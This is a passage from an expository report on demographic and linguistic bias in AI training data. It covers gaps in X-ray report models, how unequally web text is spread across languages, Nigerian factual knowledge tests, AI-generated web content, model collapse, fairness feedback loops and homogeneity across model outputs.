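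Bhosale and colleagues tried to remove information about age, sex and race from a model of the same type as LLaVA-Rad, using a method similar to the adversarial training for camera traces. As with masking, this did not reliably reduce every gap. The racial gap fell from 6.2 to 3.5 points on a measure of correctly described findings, but rose from 8.0 to 10.0 on GREEN. When the researchers compared only patients of the same sex and age group, both gaps were smaller than LLaVA-Rad's.

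*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant difference by race, sex or age in the performance of UniRG-CXR, another report-writing model. Its average score was 1.06 for White patients and 0.96 for all others. The paper calls this equitable performance, but a non-significant difference does not show that the model performs equally well for both groups, and combining all other patients could hide differences among them.

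Generative models can also pick up demographic patterns from the prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models example images with diagnoses before asking about a new one. The models learned from these examples how common a disease was in each group, and this influenced their predictions. *Hearsay* (2026) found that such models may produce a diagnosis even without an image, and that the diagnoses vary with the demographic description in the text. Because this bias does not depend on the image, researchers who want to measure the effect of X-ray settings need to keep demographic details out of the prompt.

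View position could cause the same problem in report-writing models, since their image encoders receive the same X-rays as classifiers. Lotter's remedy is harder to apply to these models, because they usually produce no single disease score to compare with a threshold. Developers could balance the views in the training data or check how often reports miss disease in each view, but whether this would narrow racial gaps is untested. Bhosale and colleagues mention imaging practices as a possible cause of the gaps but do not compare patients imaged in the same view. Researchers could test the effect of image processing more directly by changing only the contrast of an X-ray and checking whether the model reports the same findings.

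## How the digital divide shapes training data

Most of the X-ray research relies on patients from two American hospitals. Web data is similarly limited on a larger scale, because a crawl collects only what people have put online, and some groups put far more online than others. Researchers use the term "digital divide" for unequal access to the internet and unequal ability to publish on it.

### Who is online

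The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. Internet use differs far more by national income than by sex.

| Groups compared | Share using the internet, 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-income / low-income countries | 93% / 32% |
| Urban / rural residents | 82% / 63% |
| People aged 15–24 / everyone else | 86% / 74% |
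| Men / women | 79% / 74% |

Missing network coverage explains little of why people are offline. About 97% of people live within range of at least a 3G network, so even if everyone outside that range is offline, roughly seven in eight offline people live within it. Price is a more likely obstacle. In the least developed countries, a mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of national income per person, three times the usual affordability target.

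The regional figures are a year older. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use at 36% in Africa, 70% in the Arab States, 77% in Asia-Pacific, and between 88% and 93% in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States. It puts internet use in low-income countries at 23%. ITU revises its estimates for past years with each edition, so part of the rise from 23% to 32% may come from revisions rather than new users.

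### Who publishes

Many people who are online publish nothing, and others publish in a language that is not their first. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but it accounts for only 0.010% of the pages in a recent Common Crawl archive, according to *M-GATE*, a test of language models from the translation company RWS (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). *M-GATE* points out that English dominates the Philippine internet.

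When few people publish in a language, a handful of institutions can supply much of its text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of state media in FineWeb-2, an open training corpus of web pages in languages other than English. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.0% of the Hausa pages. The share was only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, because both languages have so much other text.

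Most of the Uyghur and Turkmen state media pages came from outlets under government control, while nearly all the Hausa ones came from independent outlets. A model that learns Uyghur from the web therefore learns much of it from governments. Some of the differences between languages may come from how the corpus was crawled and filtered.

### Web pages per thousand speakers

Dividing a language's web pages by its speakers shows how unequal the supply of text is. According to Foppiano, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Common Crawl's March 2026 archive contains 1.97 billion pages. Burkert and colleagues list each language's share of that archive and its number of speakers, including people who speak it as a second language. The calculation is

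pages per thousand speakers = 1,000 × share of pages × total pages / number of speakers.

English has about 809 million of the pages (41.06%) and at least 1.5 billion speakers, or about 540 pages per thousand speakers. Tamil, a language of southern India and Sri Lanka, has about 965,000 pages (0.049%) and 85 million speakers, or 11 pages per thousand.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Pages per thousand speakers |
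|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 1,290 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 870 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 540 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 110 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 35 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 11 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 5 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 2 |

Basque and Tamil have the same share of the archive, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Basque speakers live mostly in Spain and France, where nearly everyone can get online and public institutions publish in Basque. Wealth and official support seem to matter more here than the number of speakers.

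Internet access alone cannot explain gaps this large. English has about 120 times as many pages per speaker as Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. If English speakers were online at the rate of high-income countries (93%) and Kinyarwanda speakers at the rate of Africa (36%), English would have only 2.6 times as many internet users per speaker. Other causes would have to explain the remaining factor of more than 40. Kinyarwanda speakers who are online may publish less, publish in English or French, or publish in places the crawler does not cover.

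The ratios are approximate because an automatic detector identifies each page's language, and it probably undercounts some languages written in non-Latin scripts. Shares also change between crawls. Basque had 0.031% of the pages in a September 2025 crawl, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Even that share would give Basque about 800 pages per thousand speakers in an archive of the same size.

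English's share of the web does not seem to be shrinking. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, compared with 49.2% a year earlier.

### From the crawl to the training set

Before developers build a multilingual training set, they have to sort web pages by language. Common Crawl (2026) describes a test of eight language detectors on hand-labelled web text in 109 language varieties. The best one scored 60 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how much of a language's text a detector finds with how often its labels are correct. If a detector mislabels a Hausa page, the page may be left out of the training set or added to another language's data.

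Little text in African languages remains after this sorting. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a corpus that excludes English, while Russian makes up 13.3%. Wikipedia, which developers often use as an example of good text, has editions in 53 African languages, but together they hold less than 5% of its articles. The German edition alone holds 4.6%.

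The datasets that developers share are more heavily English than the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the total volume of the Hugging Face datasets it examined, and multilingual datasets that include English another 29.8%. In the same analysis, English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages and 18.5% of the world's speakers.

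Records of chatbot use are even more one-sided. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of exchanges between users and chatbots. English made up 76.3% of the sample, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8%, while Chinese speakers are an estimated 19.4% of users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each. A developer who tunes or ranks models with such conversations learns mainly what English speakers ask for and prefer.

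### Translation quality follows web share

Burkert and colleagues tested how well 53 models handle 29 languages other than English. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back. Three language models from different companies then scored from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning had survived. Their average scores agreed fairly well with those of three professional linguists on a sample of 300 translations (a correlation of 0.78).

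German averaged 0.88 and French 0.87, while Guarani averaged 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, so a tenfold increase in share tends to go with about the same gain in score, whatever the starting share.

The gain is only correlated with having more pages. Languages with more web pages usually also have more dictionaries, more professional translations and more attention from developers. If the pages themselves caused the gain, small languages would need relatively few more to improve. In an archive of 1.97 billion pages, going from 0.001% to 0.01% takes about 177,000 more pages, whereas going from 1% to 10% takes about 177 million.

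Maltese shows how much these other resources can contribute. It makes up 0.003% of the archive, the same share as Kinyarwanda, but scored about 0.74. Because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, models can learn from its large supply of professionally translated documents.

The range of inequality is probably wider than these scores show, because they cover only languages with a settled written standard. They exclude Kurdish, for example, which has two competing standards and two writing systems.

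### What models know about Nigeria

A model may process Yorùbá well and still answer questions about Nigeria incorrectly. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to distinguish weak language ability from gaps in factual knowledge about a country. Speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, and translated them into English. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, and compared the answers with official statistics.

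The table gives the average share of correct answers in English and in Yorùbá, the language with the lowest scores.

| Country asked about | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% |

When the questions were in English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Switching to Yorùbá lowered the Nigeria score by nine points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the larger problem, and for these questions they seem to be right. But the nine-point drop understates the effect of language, because the models answered few questions about Nigeria correctly even in English. For all three countries, switching to Yorùbá eliminated nearly half of the correct answers.

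The researchers also asked questions in a Nigerian language and requested the answers in English, which changed the average score by less than two points in each language. The same models answered more of these questions correctly when asked in English, so the researchers go too far in inferring that a model that fails a Nigerian question in Yorùbá does not know the fact. The results suggest that the models have trouble understanding the question or connecting it with what they know, rather than writing the answer.

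The timing of the data could explain part of the gap between countries. The answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions come from one survey report published in 2025, which may have appeared too late to be in some models' training data. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models did no better on questions based on Nigeria's 2006 census, but there were only three such questions.

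A larger test of Claude Opus 5, in English only, covered all 54 African countries. The model correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics, 96% of those on culture and 26% of those on statistics. The test had no matching questions about countries outside Africa, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakness in statistics is specific to Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite a study in which models also did much worse on numerical questions about US counties than on narrative ones.

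Models may absorb few official figures because these usually appear in tables inside PDF reports, while training data consists mostly of running text. If so, a country can publish detailed statistics and models may still contain little information about it. Whether language or missing knowledge is the greater obstacle depends on the subject. Afri-MCQA, a test of everyday culture in 15 African languages, identified language as the main obstacle.

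### English captions and photos from poorer homes

Image models have a similar problem. The 2019 study of Dollar Street photos found that object recognition accuracy varies with household income, even within one country. Caption language probably contributes, because many image collections keep only pictures with English captions. These collections would leave out a Jakarta family's photo of its kitchen if the caption were in Indonesian.

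*No Filter* (Pouget et al., 2024) studied this effect in models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Training only on English captions made the models worse at handling pictures from poorer households and non-Western settings. Popular tests based on Western pictures did not detect the loss and tended to give higher scores to models trained on English-only data. Developers who relied on those tests would have had a reason to keep filtering out captions in other languages.

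The researchers partly solved this by training a model on captions in all languages first and then on English ones. The model could then handle a wider range of cultures without doing worse on the popular tests. The study covered only recognition, so it does not show how much an image generator would gain from the same approach.

### Language and place as proxies

A user's language can indicate their ethnicity, education and income. Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa are each closely tied to an ethnic group, and in Nigeria fluent English often goes with more schooling and a higher income. A model that answers fewer questions correctly in Yorùbá than in English therefore gives worse service to people who are likely to be Yorùbá and, on average, poorer.

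The problem here is mostly a lack of training data, whereas with African American English, models associated the dialect with negative traits. A model could therefore serve Yorùbá speakers badly even if it were free of stereotypes about them.

Differences among the Nigerian languages are less certain. GPT-5.6 answered 31% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Igbo and 22% in Yorùbá, but with only 100 questions per language, this difference could be due to chance.

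Place names can also act as proxies, since neighbours often have similar incomes and may share an ethnicity. *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), an Oxford Internet Institute audit of how ChatGPT ranks places, found that it tends to favour richer, Western ones. If a chatbot ranks one district as safer or more pleasant than another because people have written more about it, or more favourably, the ranking also affects the residents. Someone who asks where to rent a flat or open a shop may avoid a district for reasons that have little to do with what it is like.

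### Gaps that newer models have narrowed

Translation to and from small languages has improved considerably. In tests by Burkert and colleagues, the average score for the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51 for the latest, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. Scores for the best-supported languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they were already near the top of the scale. The early figures are uncertain because few of the models tested date from before 2025.

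The Nigerian test also suggests that stronger models lose less accuracy in languages with little training data. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 gave 14% to 35% fewer correct answers about Nigeria when the questions were in Yorùbá instead of English. The drop was 67% to 88% for Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3.

The knowledge gap has not closed in the same way. In English, the three strongest models scored 66–79% on the American and British questions but 28–29% on the Nigerian ones. Their gap is at least 37 points, compared with an average of 30 across all eight models. Stronger models seem to do better on questions about every country, but most of the gain was for the countries where models already scored highest.

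### Community data and translation

A web crawler starts from a list of known addresses and follows links, so it can miss sites that few others link to. To collect more text, Common Crawl invites speakers of languages other than English to suggest sites for its starting list through the Web Languages Project. By September 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses. That is few compared with the 44 million hosts in the March 2026 archive, although one address can lead to many new pages.

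The suggestions also need checking, and in September 2025 Common Crawl was looking for native speakers to review its lists for 42 languages. Its language detector could not recognize seven of these languages, including Sardinian and Chokwe, a language of central Africa. The archive may therefore contain pages in these seven languages that no one can find by language.

The African Languages Lab has built what Common Crawl describes as the largest validated dataset of African text and speech so far, with 19 billion tokens in 40 languages. Olmo 3's midtraining stage alone used more than five times as many tokens. Some of the African dataset reuses material derived from Common Crawl.

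Training a model to use a language does not necessarily teach it about the places where people speak it. N-ATLaS, a model adapted for Nigeria, was trained on roughly 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but it answered only 12% of the Nigerian questions correctly in Hausa and 6% in Igbo. Its small size probably explains some of the low accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues suggest letting models look up tables of official statistics when a user asks for them, but they did not test this.

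Machine translation could produce text in underrepresented languages much faster than people can write it. However, models translate worst into the languages with the least text, and later models trained on those translations would reproduce the errors. Translation also doesn't change what a text is about, so a million American web pages translated into Igbo would still contain very little about Nigeria.

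A more cautious approach uses translations only to choose among existing pages. Common Crawl mentions a classifier, SynRank, that uses translated text as examples of good writing to filter web data in six small languages. This keeps text that people wrote, but the filter could favour pages that read like translations from English, much as other quality filters favour the style of Wikipedia.

### Consent and ownership

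More complete data is not always in a community's interest. Common Crawl writes that the content in a language ultimately belongs to its speakers. It also promises to respect the Robots Exclusion Protocol, which lets website owners tell crawlers to stay away. This protects owners who know about the protocol, but not a community whose songs or family stories someone else has posted. Volunteers can also suggest a site for crawling without having written anything on it.

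Once a community's pages are in the archive, anyone can download them, including companies that charge that community for access to their models. Paying contributors or letting communities license their own collections could give them more control, but it would probably make the data slower to collect and harder to share. Some communities may reasonably prefer a weaker chatbot to losing control of their texts.

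## Training on AI-generated data

Machine translation is one way model output becomes training data. Developers also generate examples on purpose, often because real data is hard to obtain. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), this practice has spread to fields including finance, education and agriculture. Language model developers use it heavily, as Olmo 3's midtraining shows. Some also train small models to imitate larger ones, although *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that the small models often lack rarer knowledge.

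Other synthetic data gets in by accident, when crawlers collect generated text and pictures that people have posted without a label.

### How much of the web is AI-generated

Estimates of the share of web content written with AI range from a tenth to about half, partly because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated how many contain text that a language model wrote or edited. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used newly published English pages from the Internet Archive. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports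 figures from the company Graphite, which counted only articles.

| Source | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | No English, August 2026 | 17.0% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
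| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Axios (Graphite) | New English articles, since early 2025 | about 50% |

Pew's two figures differ because new pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl give a publication date, so the higher figure may not hold for undated pages.

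Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages is three times Pew's. This difference is harder to explain because both teams ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on pages from the same archive. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, added a second detector, and corrected for the detectors' errors, but it is unclear how much each choice contributes to the difference.

Detectors look for patterns typical of AI writing, but they flag some human text and miss some AI text. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. When Pew compared it with a commercial detector from the same company, the two agreed in 96% of cases. They would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance, because most pages are written by people, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.61. Visokay and colleagues ran their second detector only on English pages because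 it caught only 15% of AI text in a test of other languages. Such errors make it hard for developers to follow NIST's advice to check how much of their training data is synthetic.

AI text is most common on websites that other sites rarely link to, such as those of small businesses, local groups and individuals. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-connected sites contain it, compared with 11.6% on the most-connected ones. The less-connected sites probably supply a disproportionate share of the informal and local writing in a web crawl, so crawls may be losing some of that variety.

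Dolezal and colleagues found some evidence of such a loss. AI-generated pages were more similar to each other in content than other pages were (0.070 against 0.053, where identical texts score 1). Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and similarity of style, although 83% of the American adults they surveyed believed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

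### How rare content disappears

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) report that training models indiscriminately on the output of earlier models causes irreversible defects. This process is known as model collapse.

Errors can enter in three ways. A limited sample may miss rare content by chance, a model may be unable to represent everything in its data, and the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model. The next generation of models learns these errors as if they were accurate data and adds its own. Rare content usually disappears first because each sample contains so few examples of it.

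A simple calculation shows how this works for sampling alone. Suppose that a group wrote two of the 200 texts in a training set, or 1%. A model learns this share perfectly and generates 200 new texts, which are the only training data for the next model. The probability that none of them resembles the group's writing is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

If the group disappears from the training data, it cannot come back, because later models are not trained on its writing. Otherwise, its share may still shrink or grow, and it could disappear in the next generation. The probability that the group has disappeared rises to 28% by the second generation, 53% by the fifth and about 70% by the tenth.

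To measure diversity, let p be the group's share. The probability that two randomly chosen texts include exactly one from the group is 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) is a simple measure of variety. The share in the next sample, p′, equals p on average and has a variance of p(1 − p)/200. The expected variety is therefore

E[p′(1 − p′)] = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/200).

Expected variety falls by only 0.5% per generation and takes about 138 generations to halve. After ten generations, 95% of it remains, even though the group has probably disappeared. The loss is offset by cases where the group survives, because its share grows in some of them and averages about 3.4%. Expected variety can therefore remain high while a particular group is very likely to be lost.

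Real models learn from far more than 200 texts, so a group that writes 1% of them would not disappear this way, but rarer features still could. With 20,000 texts, a feature that appears in one of every 20,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the next generation. A dialect could therefore lose a rare word even if the dialect itself is common enough to survive.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

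The calculation assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reply to fears of collapse, which is that developers can keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) summarizes this and related work as showing that enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse.

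The same example shows why. If each model adds 200 generated texts to all the earlier ones, the second batch makes up half of the data, the third a third, and so on. When batch number t arrives, expected variety shrinks by a factor of

1 − 1/(200t²).

These losses shrink so quickly that they total only about 0.3%, however many generations follow. The group's two original texts also stay in the data, so chance can no longer remove the group completely, although its share can still drift.

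Researchers largely agree about the two extremes. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that variety must disappear when AI-generated data fully replaces real data, whatever the model's capacity. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping models stable. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to what developers do.

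Full replacement is unrealistic for pretraining, since most web pages still contain no AI text and older archives remain available. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tries to imitate real development more closely. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all data so far, including synthetic examples with answers from a strong labeller. Dolezal and colleagues, however, argue that the amount of AI text on new websites has made collapse an empirical concern and no longer just a theoretical risk. They add that it is still unknown whether the problem persists when the text comes from many different models.

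Part of the disagreement is over how to define collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) draws on a list of eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues published in 2025. Under one of them, any increase in average error counts as collapse, while another requires the loss of rare real data. The choice of definition matters for small groups. If a model answers 90% of every group's questions correctly and then starts failing on every question from a group that asks 1% of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracks only the average might not notice a collapse.

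A sudden general collapse seems unlikely as long as developers keep their older data. A gradual loss of rare content is more plausible, partly because quality filters could make it worse. Text that a language model had rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored higher on such filters, so AI text may pass these filters more often than informal human writing.

Old archives also help some groups less than others. English has an enormous supply of text from before 2022, but there is little from people who are only now getting online or from speakers of languages with few web pages. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* cites the argument that model collapse may come earlier and be more severe for such languages and for marginalized communities.

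### Fairness feedback loops

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested what happens to demographic groups when models repeatedly train on other models' output. They built a chain of image generators, each trained on pictures from the one before. For each generator, they also trained a classifier on its pictures, using labels from the previous classifier, so that classifier's mistakes were treated as correct labels.

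With CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the minority gender eventually disappeared from the generated pictures. With FairFace, whose photos are more evenly balanced by race and gender, the pictures also deteriorated badly, but the balance between groups remained. The researchers found it hard to predict which kind of picture would dominate. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, everything gradually turned into something like an "8".

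One remedy, STAR, is based on algorithmic reparation, the idea that technology should help redress past discrimination instead of only treating groups equally. For each training batch, STAR draws somewhat more examples than it needs and tries to select equal numbers for every combination of group and label. If there are too few examples from a group, STAR fills the remaining places at random.

STAR preserved the balance between groups better when applied to the generators than to the classifiers. On CelebA, applying it to the generators also made the classifiers fairer but somewhat less accurate. On a dataset of coloured house numbers, it made them less fair, and on FairFace, the generators produced too few pictures of the smallest groups to choose from. STAR also needs group labels, which web data rarely has.

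Using real data for half of the training set greatly slowed the decline, in line with the research on accumulation. But Wyllie and colleagues point out that real data can also become less representative, because members of a group may stop using a model that works badly for them and so stop contributing data. In these tests, they assumed this would happen to the real half. They describe their main setup, where all synthetic data comes from the immediately preceding models, as a worst case.

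### Biographies written by a language model

Proskurina and colleagues looked for a similar loop in text. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In one version it continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in another it wrote whole biographies when given three real examples.

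After each round, the model had to match real biographies to one of two professions, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap summarizes how much more often the model identified the correct profession for one gender than for the other. The table also shows the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Round | Gender gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gender gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
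|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

When the model continued real biographies, the gap between men and women grew by almost half. The changes followed existing stereotypes, with nurses becoming easier to recognize when they were women and professors when they were men. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap grew at first but then returned almost to where it began. This later drop may not be an improvement, because the model's MMLU score was by then no better than guessing, and guessing would produce similar results for men and women.

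The researchers conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first round supports this, but in the version with continued biographies, the largest jump in bias came in round 4, after the MMLU score had fallen by more than six points. A milder experiment, which trained a fresh copy of the model in each round, supports the conclusion better. With continued biographies, its gap reached 17.9 while the MMLU score fell only to 39.1%.

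They also note that the model's perplexity kept improving, which could hide the problem from developers. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and generated text may have become easier to predict. A developer who also tested the model on fresh human writing might notice the decline sooner. The experiment covers only gender in English biographies, and much larger models may behave differently.

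### Mixed results with generated images

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) found no consistent increase in bias when they trained new models, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), on partly or fully AI-generated images. They took two collections of captioned photos and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the photos with images Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions.

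As the share of AI-generated images in the training data rose, OpenCLIP's performance gap between age groups widened on one test, while its gap between men and women narrowed and its gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the OpenCLIP comparisons showed no clear trend. In a captioning model, a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1, but gender bias did not change consistently.

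Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The original photos were already very unbalanced, with about ten times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in one test set, so the generated pictures may have added little new bias. Stable Diffusion also often blurred faces, which may have kept models from learning gender or age. If so, this benefit could disappear as generators improve.

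The prompts may also have affected the result. Seshadri and colleagues found much less bias amplification with training captions than with short prompts. Chen and colleagues used full captions written for real photos, whereas people who post generated pictures may use much shorter prompts. They also ran only one round of training, so a small bias could not build up.

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) explain amplification more generally, finding that it is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose 80% of the nurses in the training pictures are women. A generator that draws women 80% of the time preserves the imbalance, but one that always draws the most typical nurse produces only women. The next model then learns from more skewed data, even if the prompt and training method stay the same.

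In Seshadri and colleagues' study, women made up 25% of the training pictures of engineers and about 10% of the generated ones. An equal mixture of the two would contain about 17.5% women, so training on it could strengthen the stereotype. Some people deliberately ask for female engineers, which would partly offset this effect.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can search synthetic data for prejudiced statements before they train on it, but research on subliminal learning suggests that this may not catch everything that could bias a model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on these numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes developed the same obsession.

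The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a smaller Qwen model, but Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models. The effect is therefore a greater concern when a developer uses one version of a model to train another than when a crawler collects text from many sources.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. If this is right, the risk depends on both the training method and the data.

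These experiments do not establish that prejudice passes from model to model in the same way as an obsession with cats, which is not a demographic bias. To test this, researchers could give a teacher model a prejudice against speakers of a dialect, train a student model on number sequences the teacher generates, and then run a matched guise test on the student. If the student showed the same prejudice, that would be worrying because the training data would contain no dialect, names or other proxies that a developer could look for.

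### Rewritten dialect and translated pages

Language models may remove dialect when they edit text. Developers sometimes use models to rewrite web pages into cleaner training data, and many people use chatbots to polish their own writing. Reward models steer answers towards Standard American English, so a rewritten blog post in African American English could easily lose its habitual "be" while keeping its meaning.

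Researchers could measure this by having models rewrite pages written in African American English and counting the dialect features before and after. They would also need to check whether the surviving features still follow the dialect's grammar, because a caricature could score well on a simple count.

The writer may still benefit from the change. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help people take part in online discussions if they are less confident readers or writers, or are writing in a second language. A job applicant may also have good reasons to want a cover letter in standard English. The loss occurs when developers train a model on millions of such texts, and it learns to assign a low probability to other ways of writing.

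Thompson and colleagues (2024), cited by Dolezal and colleagues, found that machine-translated text makes up a large share of the web in low-resource languages. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 17% combines all non-English pages, so it does not show how the share differs between languages. Their detectors also look for the style of language models and may miss the output of older translation software.

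In a language with few web pages per speaker, such as Kinyarwanda, even a modest number of bad translations could noticeably change what a model learns. Using only text from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 would not remove them, because websites were using machine translation long before then. Native speakers could check samples from the sites that supply the most text, which would at least show whether a few machine-translated sites dominate a language's data.

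## Outputs and decisions that grow alike

Outputs can become less varied over several generations of models. Models released in the same year can also resemble one another, even if none trained on another's output, because they often learn from overlapping web data and go through similar instruction tuning. They may write similar stories, describe groups in similar ways and turn down the same job applicants.

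### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with GPT-4 and chose 100 for their main test. Each of 25 models answered each of those 100 requests 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They then calculated the cosine similarity between answers, where 1 is the maximum.

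A model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. In descriptions of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Answers to different requests usually had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They used pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a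 river and another comparing it to a thief.

Depending on how the researchers told ideas apart, 20% to 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the metaphors about time. A plot by Jiang and colleagues had shown two main groups, which described time as a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 answers from the original study's models, and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. The other comparisons were varied but rare, and none formed a second large group. This corrects the description of two main groups, but the answers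 still seem to vary little. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so it is not a typical example.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just reflect human habits. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a language model. There is some evidence from other creative tasks in a study by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim, Garg and colleagues quote in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

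This narrowing is common but not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can also be more varied than the texts the model is supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset.

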